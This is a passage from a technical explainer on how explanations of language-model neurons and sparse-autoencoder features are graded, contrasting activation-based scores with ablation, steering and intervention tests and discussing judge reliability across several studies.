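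EleutherAI's report describes a feature of Pythia, a family of open models, that was active on function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found nothing that these tokens had in common. When it was also given the feature's top promoted tokens, which were "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun, it changed its answer to one about female pronouns. EleutherAI thinks the true explanation is that the feature promotes gendered pronouns.

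## Why can the usual scores not confirm an explanation about the output?

Even if "promotes female pronouns" were the true explanation of L4_12420, the Pythia feature that is active on function words and punctuation marks, the usual scores would have trouble confirming it. In detection and fuzzing, the scorer judges where a feature is active, but this explanation describes what the model writes next. The scorer can use it only indirectly, by guessing where Pythia would expect "she" or "her". EleutherAI pointed this out in its own report and concluded that such explanations need causal scoring, which means changing the feature and observing the output.

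### A true explanation can score badly

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that Pythia gives to a female pronoun after the text $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the scorer's own estimate. Assume that the feature is active exactly where $p(x)$ is above a threshold $\tau$. The scorer can do no better than to answer yes wherever $q(x)$ is above some threshold $\tau'$, and its balanced accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12\Big[P\big(q(x)>\tau' \mid p(x)>\tau\big)+P\big(q(x)\le\tau' \mid p(x)\le\tau\big)\Big]$$

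Both terms measure how often the scorer's predictions match Pythia's. Even though we assume the explanation is true, it scores 1 only if those predictions always match.

A more capable scorer won't necessarily match Pythia's predictions better. After "George Eliot published Middlemarch in 1871, and", a strong model that has learned Eliot was a woman will predict "she", while a weaker one may predict "he". If Pythia predicts "he", the feature is off and the scorer's yes counts as an error. The rest of the excerpt can also mislead the scorer. In "Maria finished her shift and drove home", Pythia may well predict "she" after "and", but the excerpt shows the scorer that the next word is "drove". A scorer that takes the explanation literally would do even worse, because it would look for a pronoun inside the brackets, find "and" or a comma, and reject every correctly bracketed example.

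A useless explanation can beat the true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuzzing test has 100 examples with the brackets on active tokens and 100 with the brackets on randomly chosen inactive ones:

| Explanation | Active examples accepted | Inactive examples accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| promotes female pronouns | 65 | 20 | 0.725 |
| function words and punctuation marks | 100 | 45 | 0.775 |

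The useless explanation fits all the active tokens, and it fits fewer than half of the random ones because many tokens in English text are nouns, verbs and pieces of names. It would score poorly in detection, since nearly every excerpt, active or random, contains a function word. The true explanation might do well in detection, because the active excerpts would mostly be about women and the random ones would not. But "passages about women" would do just as well, so a good score would not show that the feature promotes anything.

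We could avoid the guesswork by running Pythia itself and marking the places where it gives "she" a high probability. The true explanation would then score well, but the same explanation would also score well for a feature that only tracks when a pronoun is likely and has no effect on Pythia's prediction.

EleutherAI found this feature while explaining all the features in a circuit, a set of connected features that other researchers had linked to a task on short biographies. The circuit's early layers contain features that are active on pronouns and gendered names and are easy to explain from their activations. Features towards the end of the circuit, including L4_12420, are active on many unrelated tokens. EleutherAI names two other Pythia features that look meaningless from their activations but promote sets of related tokens.

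### Two neurons that are active on full stops

Conversely, an explanation can score well without identifying the feature's effect on the output. For example, OpenAI's neuron for full stops might signal a capital letter or count sentences. If it signals a capital letter, removing it should make "the" more likely relative to "The" straight after the full stop. If it counts sentences, removing it might change nothing there and affect the output only several sentences later, perhaps where the model would normally end a paragraph.

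The explanations "full stops, to signal a capital letter" and "full stops, to count sentences" would both score highly for either neuron, because both would lead the scorer to mark the same tokens.

No activation-based score can confirm an explanation of what a neuron does to the output. If we reversed the sign of all of a neuron's output weights, it would lower the logits it used to raise, but its activations on a given text would stay the same. Every explanation of the neuron would therefore keep the same score.

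This matters for real neurons, such as the entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small that is active on repeated passages. The explanation "helps to continue repeated text" would probably get a good activation-based score, although the neuron does the opposite.

When OpenAI published the method, it also warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they are "simply describing a correlation".

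### How accurate are the best-scoring explanations?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons both by observing activations and by changing them. For the observational test, they randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on no other text.

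A neuron may stay inactive on text that fits its explanation, or activate on text that doesn't, and each failure needs its own test sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

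The F1 score combines precision (0.64) and recall (0.50), and is 1 for a perfect explanation. The average F1 score was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contain information about when the neurons are active. But the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. This is partly because the simulation scores covered a narrow range, as every explanation in the sample had scored at least 0.8.

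The errors often followed a pattern:

- A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". It tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". GPT-4 had described the words and missed the preposition before them.
- A neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about equally active on "major", "significant" and "enormous". Among 100 explanations with errors of this kind that the researchers inspected, at least six involved opposites.
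- In most cases, the unexplained activations had nothing to do with the explanation but did form a coherent group of their own.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a high simulation score can coexist with errors like these. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000" and the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong half the time. In top-and-random scoring, all five of the strongest excerpts contain "2000". The explanation loses points only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $s$ of all excerpts contains it, the probability of that is

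$$1-(1-s)^5 \approx 5s$$

With $s$ at one in a thousand, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

Vague wording makes the problem worse, because we can't test an explanation without knowing what it covers. One of GPT-4's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's release contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language.

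### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

The intervention test in the same study checks whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in the neuron's explanation. It uses activation patching, the technique used to find the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large. As an example, Huang and colleagues describe copying a neuron's activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, and later layers rely on it, the model should now answer 2001.

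Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, which together cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. They wrote two tasks for each and kept only prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly:

| Concept | Share of explanations | Example prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also | played |
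| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | We saw the trees, which | were |

Each task had 256 pairs of prompts. The score was the share of pairs in which the model gave the other prompt's answer. Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, the researchers replaced groups of neurons, from the top 1% to all of them. They ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by the simulation score of GPT-4's explanations for the concept, and by how closely each neuron's activation followed the concept in the test prompts.

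On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did no better than random groups. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations still did far worse than ranking neurons by activation. Huang and colleagues concluded that someone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well by choosing neurons at random. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

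These results count against GPT-4's explanations, with some qualifications. The test may have had little chance of succeeding for the rarer concepts. Only 0.3% of explanations mention time expressions, so even a group of 1% of the neurons would probably consist mostly of neurons with other explanations. Numbers, the one concept on which the explanations beat chance, were also the most common. The failure to find a single influential neuron may also have more to do with the tasks than with neurons in general, since the "an" neuron had a large effect by itself.

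The ranking by activation worked well, which complicates the case against activation data. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect, and the researchers chose them without measuring any effect. Activations can therefore be a good guide to which neurons carry information that the model needs for a task. GPT-4's explanations had lost much of that information, even when their simulation scores were 0.8 or more. The ranking also doesn't show what a neuron does with the information. Replacing an activation that carries the number 2 can change the answer to a unit conversion whether the neuron promotes digits, suppresses them or passes the number on to a later layer.

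### Explanations that depend on the text collection

OpenAI's warning about unfamiliar text has an older precedent. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google model from 2018 that reads a whole sentence at once. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and listed the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the list depended on the collection:

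| Collection | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | A person taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

Each list suggests a clear explanation, but the three explanations are unrelated. To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from real neurons and in 14% of the random sets. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

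Directions chosen at random in the model's internal space did as well as neurons, with annotators finding patterns in 82% of the sets. A random direction has no particular role in the model, so a clear pattern in a neuron's strongest examples is poor evidence that the neuron has a particular role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of the space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. The annotators' eagerness to find patterns contributed too, as some found far more than others.

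Some of the structure was real. The researchers also counted how often a particular word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, but only 1.9% showed the pattern in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. Using a single collection would therefore overstate the number of consistent pairs more than tenfold.

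Detection and fuzzing don't catch this when the scorer's excerpts come from the same collection as the explainer's. The explanation "Questions about the meaning of songs" would probably score well on more Quora questions and badly on Wikipedia. The study covered neurons in an older kind of model, with one activation per sentence, and current pipelines use larger and more varied text, so the effect may be weaker for SAE features.

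Some evidence suggests that the choice of text still matters for them, since the number of dead features in an SAE depends on it. Paulo and colleagues also compared their 131,000-feature SAE with a 16,000-feature one. On the same web text, 30% of the larger SAE's features were active fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10% of the smaller one's. They took this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

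An explanation of a feature's effect may be more stable, because the feature adds the same direction to the internal vector in every text. Later layers can still process that direction differently from one text to another.

### Grading by activation in 2026

Researchers still grade explanations this way three years after OpenAI's warning. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) is about crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but use one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty designed to make one feature dominate each neuron's input. To check that the features were still interpretable, they had GPT-4o write explanations from tokens on which each feature was active or inactive, then judge whether new tokens fitted. GPT-4o accepted 88% of the active tokens and rejected 92% of the inactive ones, almost the same as without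 the penalty (90% and 91%).

The study concluded that the penalty does not compromise interpretability, but its result supports this only for explanations of when the features are active. The penalty acts on what the features contribute to later neurons, and the study did not test whether that contribution had become easier or harder to describe.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, July 2026) used OpenAI's pipeline to score explanations, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the paper's SAE, each feature's activation fades over the following tokens at a rate learned for that feature. Explanations of the features that fade quickly scored 0.93 in a small Pythia model and 0.89 in Gemma 2 2B, while explanations of the slowest-fading 1% scored 0.84 and 0.79.

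The study also included an intervention, but it did not involve the explanations. Gemma 2 2B read records of an AI agent's work and answered whether each contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. Luo and colleagues pushed the model's internal vector along directions built from different groups of features and measured how much the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" changed. The slow features had the largest and most consistent effect.

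The group with the lower explanation scores therefore had more influence on the answer. This is only one task, and it favours features that retain information for a long time. But anyone who had used the scores to choose which features to study would have started with the less influential group. Luo and colleagues note that grading token by token is a poor match for features that accumulate information over a passage.

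*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research on SAE features, treats an intervention, steering, as the test that separates "superficial activation correlates" from mechanisms that researchers can use.

### What the activation-based scores are good for

The main practical argument for these scores is that they take few resources to compute and agree reasonably well with human judgement. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this agreement with a new task that uses no explanation. A person saw five excerpts, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick out the fifth. People averaged 65% accuracy over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Across features, human accuracy correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores.

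The agreement between the scores and people's judgements is good evidence that the scores measure something people also notice. But both the people and the scorers were judging when a feature is active, so their agreement is not evidence about what the feature does to the output. Paulo and Belrose describe the standard approach as "entirely correlational", and their replacement is also based on activations.

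Activation-based scores are the right test for many explanations. "Mentions of coffee" describes where a feature is active, and checking it against activations tests exactly that. The scores have faults, such as false cases that are too easy to rule out, but better test text can fix them. It is harder to know which features need only this kind of explanation, because a high score doesn't rule out an important effect on the output. EleutherAI notes that the boundary is blurry, since a feature that looks like an input feature may have an important effect that the explainer can't detect.

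The scores might still indirectly indicate effects on the output if features that are easy to explain from their activations also tended to have clear effects. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ease of explanation with steering performance across 90 SAEs for three models. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could predict from explanations which texts activate the features. They then steered the model with 100 of the features, and a language model judged whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

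Wang and colleagues measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's coefficient, which compares the SAEs two at a time. It is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.298, so the scores agreed on about 65% of the pairs and disagreed on about 35%. The link was strongest for the SAEs with the fewest active features per token (0.54) and absent for those with the most. When they steered only with features that, when amplified, strongly affected the model's confidence in its next token, the coefficient fell to about zero.

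So an SAE with better activation-based scores is somewhat more likely to be good for steering. But these are averages over whole SAEs, and a weak relationship between averages can't confirm the explanation of a particular feature.

Paulo and colleagues propose using the scores to filter out poor explanations and as feedback to train better explainers. Both uses would work against true explanations like "promotes female pronouns", which could score lower than a description of the surrounding text. Transluce's method keeps the candidate with the highest simulation score, so it has the same bias.

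Explanations that cover both what activates a feature and how it affects the output avoid this problem only in part. For the Gemma feature that is active in passages about business competition and makes the model write about war, an activation-based score can confirm the part about business competition but not the part about war. If the explanation wrongly said that the feature promotes words about peace, the scorer would mark much the same passages and the score would hardly change.

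## What do tests that change the feature and watch the output show?

Researchers can check directly whether the Gemma feature makes the model write about war by ablating the feature or steering with it, then comparing the model's output with the explanation. OpenAI's 2023 project included a grade based on changing neurons, but that grade tested only explanations of when a neuron is active.

### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

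Bills and colleagues called this grade ablation scoring. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the researchers swapped a neuron's real activations for the ones the simulator had predicted from the explanation, and measured how far GPT-2 XL's predictions moved. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation at every token. The score compares the two changes:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

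Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output for the text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over the tokens. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical. If the simulated activations change the output by 0.002 and the constant average changes it by 0.008, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.008 = 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0.

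Unlike correlation, the ablation score gives little weight to errors on tokens where the neuron hardly affects the output. But an explanation affects this score only through $s(x)$, so the two rival explanations of OpenAI's full-stop neuron would get the same score.

The grade also took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. According to the paper's credits, Leo Gao looked into predicting the effects of ablation, but the published method has no grade for such predictions.

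*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) applied the same idea to many neurons at once. The researchers explained the neurons of a sparse MLP, a wide network that imitates one layer of the subject model and has few neurons active at a time. A language model then predicted each neuron's activation from its explanation and the surrounding text. Replacing the real activations with these predictions raised the subject model's prediction error about as much as replacing the MLP's whole output with zeros. An SAE on the same layer gave similar results.

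One plausible reason is that when a feature is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false activations than true ones. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000 and the simulator wrongly marks 1% of the others, there are about ten false activations for every true one. The researchers concluded that explanations would need much more detail. Their result concerns what activates the features, since the test didn't require predicting how the features affect the output.

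### Does steering make the explanation more probable?

Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues proposed, grades an explanation of the effect itself. They steer the feature while the subject model continues a text, and give the result to another language model, the scorer. The score is the increase in the log-probability of the explanation, compared with text the subject model wrote without steering:

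$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\mathcal{G}_I(x)}\big[\log p_{\mathcal M}(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{G}(x)}\big[\log p_{\mathcal M}(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the explanation and $p_{\mathcal M}$ is the scorer's probability. $\mathcal{G}_I(x)$ is the distribution of texts the subject model writes from $x$ under the intervention $I$, and $\mathcal{G}(x)$ is the distribution without it. In practice, Paulo and colleagues draw one text with the intervention and one without it for each prompt, then average over the prompts.

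For the feature that promotes words about reputation, suppose the scorer gives the explanation a log-probability of −20 after the steered text and −26 after the clean text. The score for this prompt is −20 − (−26) = 6, so the explanation is about 400 times as probable after the steered text ($e^6 \approx 403$). If steering makes no difference on a second prompt, that prompt scores 0 and the average falls to 3. The average would also be 3 if both prompts scored 3, so it doesn't distinguish a strong effect in some contexts from a moderate effect in all of them.

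The scores are also hard to compare between features. A log-probability can't rise above 0, so an explanation that starts at −26 can gain up to 26, while a one-word explanation that starts at −8 can gain at most 8. Longer explanations tend to start lower, so they have more room to gain. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are not adjusted for length.

For each feature, they sampled 40 passages of 64 tokens in which the feature is normally active, spread evenly from weak activations to strong ones. They made each passage into a prompt by cutting it off at the first token on which the feature was active, and used 10 prompts to write the explanation and 30 to score it. Starting at the last token of the prompt, they added a fixed amount to the feature while the model wrote up to eight more tokens.

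The scorer was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions and has better-calibrated probabilities. It read the passage, then a sentence that began "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and ended with the explanation. The prompt also included worked examples. In one, a passage with "her" and "she" in a definition from information theory was labelled "she/her pronouns". This label is close to the explanation of the Pythia feature that detection and fuzzing could not properly test.

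Llama 3.1 8B also wrote the explanations. It saw only the prompts and the tokens whose probability rose most at the next position, not the generated text. For example, after "Given 4x is less than 10,", these tokens were "4", "10", "40" and "2", and the sample answer was "numbers". An explanation therefore describes an effect on one token, but the scorer checks it against up to eight tokens.

### Why the strength has to be fixed

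A strong enough intervention makes any feature easy to explain. If steering forces the model to repeat one word, the explanation "the word 'purchase'" will fit the text perfectly, even if the feature has no such role at normal strength. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's clean and steered predictions for the next token. For a single text, with $p$ for the clean probabilities and $q$ for the steered ones,

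$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 before steering and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after. The divergence is $0.5\log 2 + 0 + 0.25\log 0.5 \approx 0.17$. The researchers adjusted the amount added to each feature until the average divergence was within about 10% of the target.

If steering gives a share $r$ of the probability to a word that was previously very unlikely and shrinks everything else in proportion, the divergence is about $-\log(1-r)$. The divergence of 0.25 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used in their three-way judge test corresponds to a share of 22%, and their higher value of 0.5 to 39%. If the share stayed at 22% for eight consecutive tokens, the word would appear at least once in 86% of texts ($1-e^{-2}$). These are large effects for a single feature, so it isn't surprising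 that a judge can often recognise them.

Matching the divergence makes the effects equally large, but the activations needed can differ greatly. A feature that strongly affects the next token may reach the target divergence at an activation it often has in ordinary text. A feature that passes information to later layers may need an activation many times higher than any it has naturally, and the score does not reflect that difference.

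### What the scores showed in Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues report their main results for layer 32. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, especially under stronger interventions. The trained features' explanations also scored higher than explanations shuffled between features. Random directions had no describable effect even in late layers, where the model's own features scored best.

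The two baselines rule out the possibility that the results come only from a language model finding a plausible theme in any steered text and then recognising it again. They provide much less evidence about any single explanation, because even a rough explanation can beat a randomly chosen one, as in the three-way judge test.

Each feature in this layer has two explanations, one written from activating text and scored by fuzzing, the other written from changed probabilities and scored by intervention. The slight negative correlation between the two scores therefore compares how easy it is to describe what activates a feature with how easy it is to describe the feature's effect. It doesn't measure how well fuzzing would grade an explanation of the effect, and it is too weak to predict which individual features have clear effects.

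### Broad explanations that fit too much

Some later studies have changed the judge's task, though *SAEExplainer* (2026) still uses the choice between three sets of steered texts. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes feature descriptions in a structured language, has GPT-4o mini decide whether the description fits continuations of random text when the feature is steered and when it is ablated. *Circuit Insights* (2025) scales the feature up, scales it with a negative sign or removes it, and a language model judges whether the described concept becomes more or less frequent as expected. This tests the direction of the effect. An explanation that claims a feature promotes words about war when it suppresses them should fail, because those words would become rarer as the feature was scaled up.

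None of these tasks does much to penalise a description that is too general. Liu and colleagues ran into the problem while developing their own output score. Their first version took the ten tokens whose logits rose most under steering and rewarded an explanation for the share it covered. A broad explanation could cover all ten and get a high score even if the tokens had little in common. The next version used 30 tokens and added the ones whose logits fell most:

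$$S_{\mathrm{out}}=\frac{\sum_{v\in T^+}a_v\,\Delta(v)-\sum_{v\in T^-}a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta(v)}$$

$T^+$ and $T^-$ are the lists of raised and lowered tokens, $\Delta(v)$ is the change in a token's logit, and $a_v$ is 1 if the judge marks the token as covered by the explanation and 0 if not. An explanation passes with a score of at least 0.5. The current version uses the same formula and adjusts the steering strength for each feature.

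Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "paw" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2 and "angry" by 1:

| Explanation | Raised tokens covered | Lowered tokens covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| affectionate words | 5 of 6 | 0 | 0.83 |
| adjectives | 5 of 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| any English word | 6 of 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

With the penalty, "adjectives" scores well below "affectionate words". But an explanation that covers every token scores 1 minus the ratio of the listed tokens' total fall to their total rise, so it passes whenever the total fall is at most half the total rise. An explanation can also include things that are in neither list without lowering its score. "Affectionate words and chemical elements" would also score 0.83, because none of the five tokens is an element.

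Of these tests, this one comes closest to a prediction about the output, since it uses measured changes in logits and covers particular tokens. But the judge only decides which tokens on a short list fit the explanation, and doesn't have to find the tokens or estimate how much their logits will change.

### Natural and unnatural activations

Steering shows what a feature can do when a researcher forces it to a chosen value, which may not be what it does in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reduce the difference between steered and ordinary behaviour by steering in passages where the feature is already active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used neutral openings instead. At high steering strengths, the choice of context matters less because the model's output breaks down. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, quality scores fell when the steering factor exceeded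 2, and at 3 or more the model mostly repeated tokens.

In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues tested Arad and colleagues' finding that steering improved a good deal after dropping features with low output scores. They applied this filter to the smaller model under the benchmark's official rules and did not see the gain. They could not identify the cause, because the two studies differ in the size of the model, the judge, the sample of instructions and the rule for choosing a steering strength. Switching between the two rules for choosing a strength, on the same generated texts, changed the average score from 0.140 to 0.105.

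Ablation avoids unnatural values, at least for SAE features, which are off most of the time, but its effects are often too small to see in the generated text. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of "she" in a sentence about Maria, where "she" already has odds of 50 to 1. Removing the feature lowers the odds to about 6.8 to 1, and the probability from 98% to 87%. The model will write "she" in nearly every continuation either way, so a judge comparing the texts would probably conclude that the feature does nothing. The effect is clear only in the probabilities, which Liu and Deng examined in their ablations.

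Ablation also gives no information about a feature on text where it is off. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, show how this can distort a comparison. They ablated features from a 32,768-feature SAE in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small on film reviews and measured the change in the gap between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful". They compared these effects with prior estimates of each feature's influence, made both for single sentences and on average. The single-sentence estimates seemed much better at identifying the features with large effects (a rank correlation of 0.41, against −0.27 for the averages). But many of the features that ranked highly on average were inactive in the sentence being tested, so ablating them changed nothing. Among active features only, the single-sentence estimates had no advantage (0.20 against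 0.29).

A method can also do better on the size of an effect than on its direction. In the steering experiments of Xie and Al-Moubayed, the averaged estimates had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the change in the logit gap, but −0.05 with its signed value. The estimates came from a small classifier trained on the SAE's activations. Part of the failure may be due to this classifier, since it may not use the features as GPT-2 does. An explanation can likewise name the right tokens but get the sign wrong, and a test that measures only size won't detect the error.

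### Effects that pass through later layers

Including the later layers makes a test's result more realistic but harder to interpret. For example, when Arad and colleagues steered their "contact" feature, the text repeated "lenses". Someone who read only that text would explain the feature as promoting words about eyesight.

During generation, each new token becomes part of the text the model reads next. If steering leads the model to write "trade war" once, the following words may be about tariffs whether or not the feature promotes such words. Paulo and colleagues limited the continuations to eight tokens, which leaves less room for this effect. But a short continuation would miss a neuron that counts sentences and changes the output only when a paragraph is about to end.

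Ablation can also underestimate what a part of the model normally contributes, because later layers may compensate when that part is missing, as Neo and colleagues suggested for attention heads. Steering can overestimate the contribution if it pushes the internal vector so far from normal that later layers respond in ways they never do on ordinary text.

### Errors from the autoencoder

An SAE rebuilds the internal vector only approximately. If a researcher encodes the vector $\phi$, changes one feature from $a$ to $a'$ and passes the decoded result on to the next layer, the total change is

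$$\hat\phi' - \phi = (a'-a)\,d_i + (\hat\phi-\phi)$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\hat\phi$ is the SAE's reconstruction before the edit. The first term is the intervention. The second is the SAE's error, and it affects the output even when $a' = a$. Without a correction, the researcher would attribute its effect to the feature.

Researchers usually correct for the reconstruction error in one of two ways. For their ablations, Paulo and colleagues computed the error from a clean reconstruction and added it back after the edit, which leaves only the first term. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the edited run with one in which they encoded and decoded the vector without editing it. The error is then the same in both runs, but the subject model works from a distorted vector in both, and the feature's effect on that vector may differ from its effect on the original. The first method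 seems preferable for checking an explanation because it measures the feature in the model as it normally runs. Steering by adding a multiple of $d_i$ directly to the original vector has the same advantage.

### How reliable are the judges?

Most of these tests also depend on a language model's reading of the output. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the output and functional judgements that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had made in their study of 250 features. The functional score rates how well an explanation connects a feature's input to its effect. The two judges agreed on 87.1% of the pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. If most explanations pass, much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two judges who each passed 80% of explanations at random would agree 68% of the time.

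The two judge models' output scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 and differed by 0.13 on average, on a scale where the pass mark is 0.5. This is stable enough to compare methods, but an explanation near the pass mark could easily pass with one judge and fail with the other. Agreement between the two models also can't rule out a shared error. Liu and colleagues compared their functional score with the ratings of two researchers on 40 features and found rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. This supports the functional score, but only indirectly supports the output score, which requires the judge to make many small decisions about single tokens.

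### How often do interventions succeed?

Steering with a labelled feature often fails, even when the test is a simple word search. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models mention ten topics, including coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", and counted an intervention as a success if the word or phrase appeared in the 30-token output. They regarded this as an easy test that would show roughly the best the methods can do.

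They found SAE features by searching the labels on Neuronpedia, so the experiment also tests those labels. To steer, they set the chosen feature to a multiple of the highest feature activation at that token, so that it dominated the others. For comparison, they also used vocabulary projection in reverse, raising a word's logit and converting the change back into an internal vector. They did the same with the tuned lens, a version of the projection with a learned correction for each layer.

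The two projection methods generally worked best. They succeeded in roughly 50% and 60% of the outputs that were still about as coherent as the model's normal text. SAE features needed much larger edits to work reasonably often, and the text got worse. In one edited Gemma output, the writer says the coolest wildlife they had ever seen was "a yoga class in a tree". When the model could follow instructions, asking it to talk about the topic gave better text than any of the interventions.

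Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAE results mainly on noisy labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee", for example, may encode beans and coffee beans, and so raise mentions of coffee only some of the time. The labels are probably part of the problem, and the coffee features of Ronge and colleagues show how wrong labels can be, but at least two other things may have contributed. Even if a label correctly describes what activates a feature, the feature may not promote the same word, and a search for "coffee" on Neuronpedia will mostly find features that recognise the word. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, the edited vectors also contained the SAE's reconstruction error, so the edit was never zero, even at the lowest strength.

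Bhalla and colleagues also found that the SAE edits pointed in almost entirely different directions from the projection edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded. They suggest that SAE features represent past tokens more than future ones, which fits what Arad and colleagues found in early and middle layers. But Bhalla and colleagues measured the direction of the whole edit, so part of the difference could come from the reconstruction error, which has nothing to do with the topic. Repeating the comparison with the error added back would show how much of the difference it explains.

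### Predicting the change itself

Intervention scoring, the three-way choice and the later variants all check whether an explanation fits text that a model has already written under steering, or tokens whose probabilities have already changed. Simulation scoring sets a harder task on the input side, because the scorer must predict each token's activation before seeing any activations. An equivalent output test would give a scorer the explanation and a particular text, and ask it to predict how removing the feature will change the probability of each possible next token. No published test up to October 2026 appears to do this. The output score of Liu and colleagues comes closest, but its judge sees which tokens changed.

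The explanation "promotes female pronouns" fits any steered text full of "she" and "her", but it doesn't specify how much the Pythia feature raises the probability of "she" or in which contexts. The increase could be from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 60%, and it might occur after "Maria finished her shift and" but not after "The engine stopped and". Two features that differ in these ways could pass every current test with the same explanation. This omission matters most for features whose effect is moderate or depends on the text.

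An entropy neuron would be even harder to judge. Steering with it makes the model's text a little more varied, and a judge reading a few dozen tokens would have trouble matching that to "makes the model less sure". The current tests might therefore reject a correct explanation. A scorer that had to predict probabilities could easily use the explanation, predicting that likely tokens become less likely and unlikely ones more likely in any text.

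## Do stronger, trained or experimenting explainers remove these limits?

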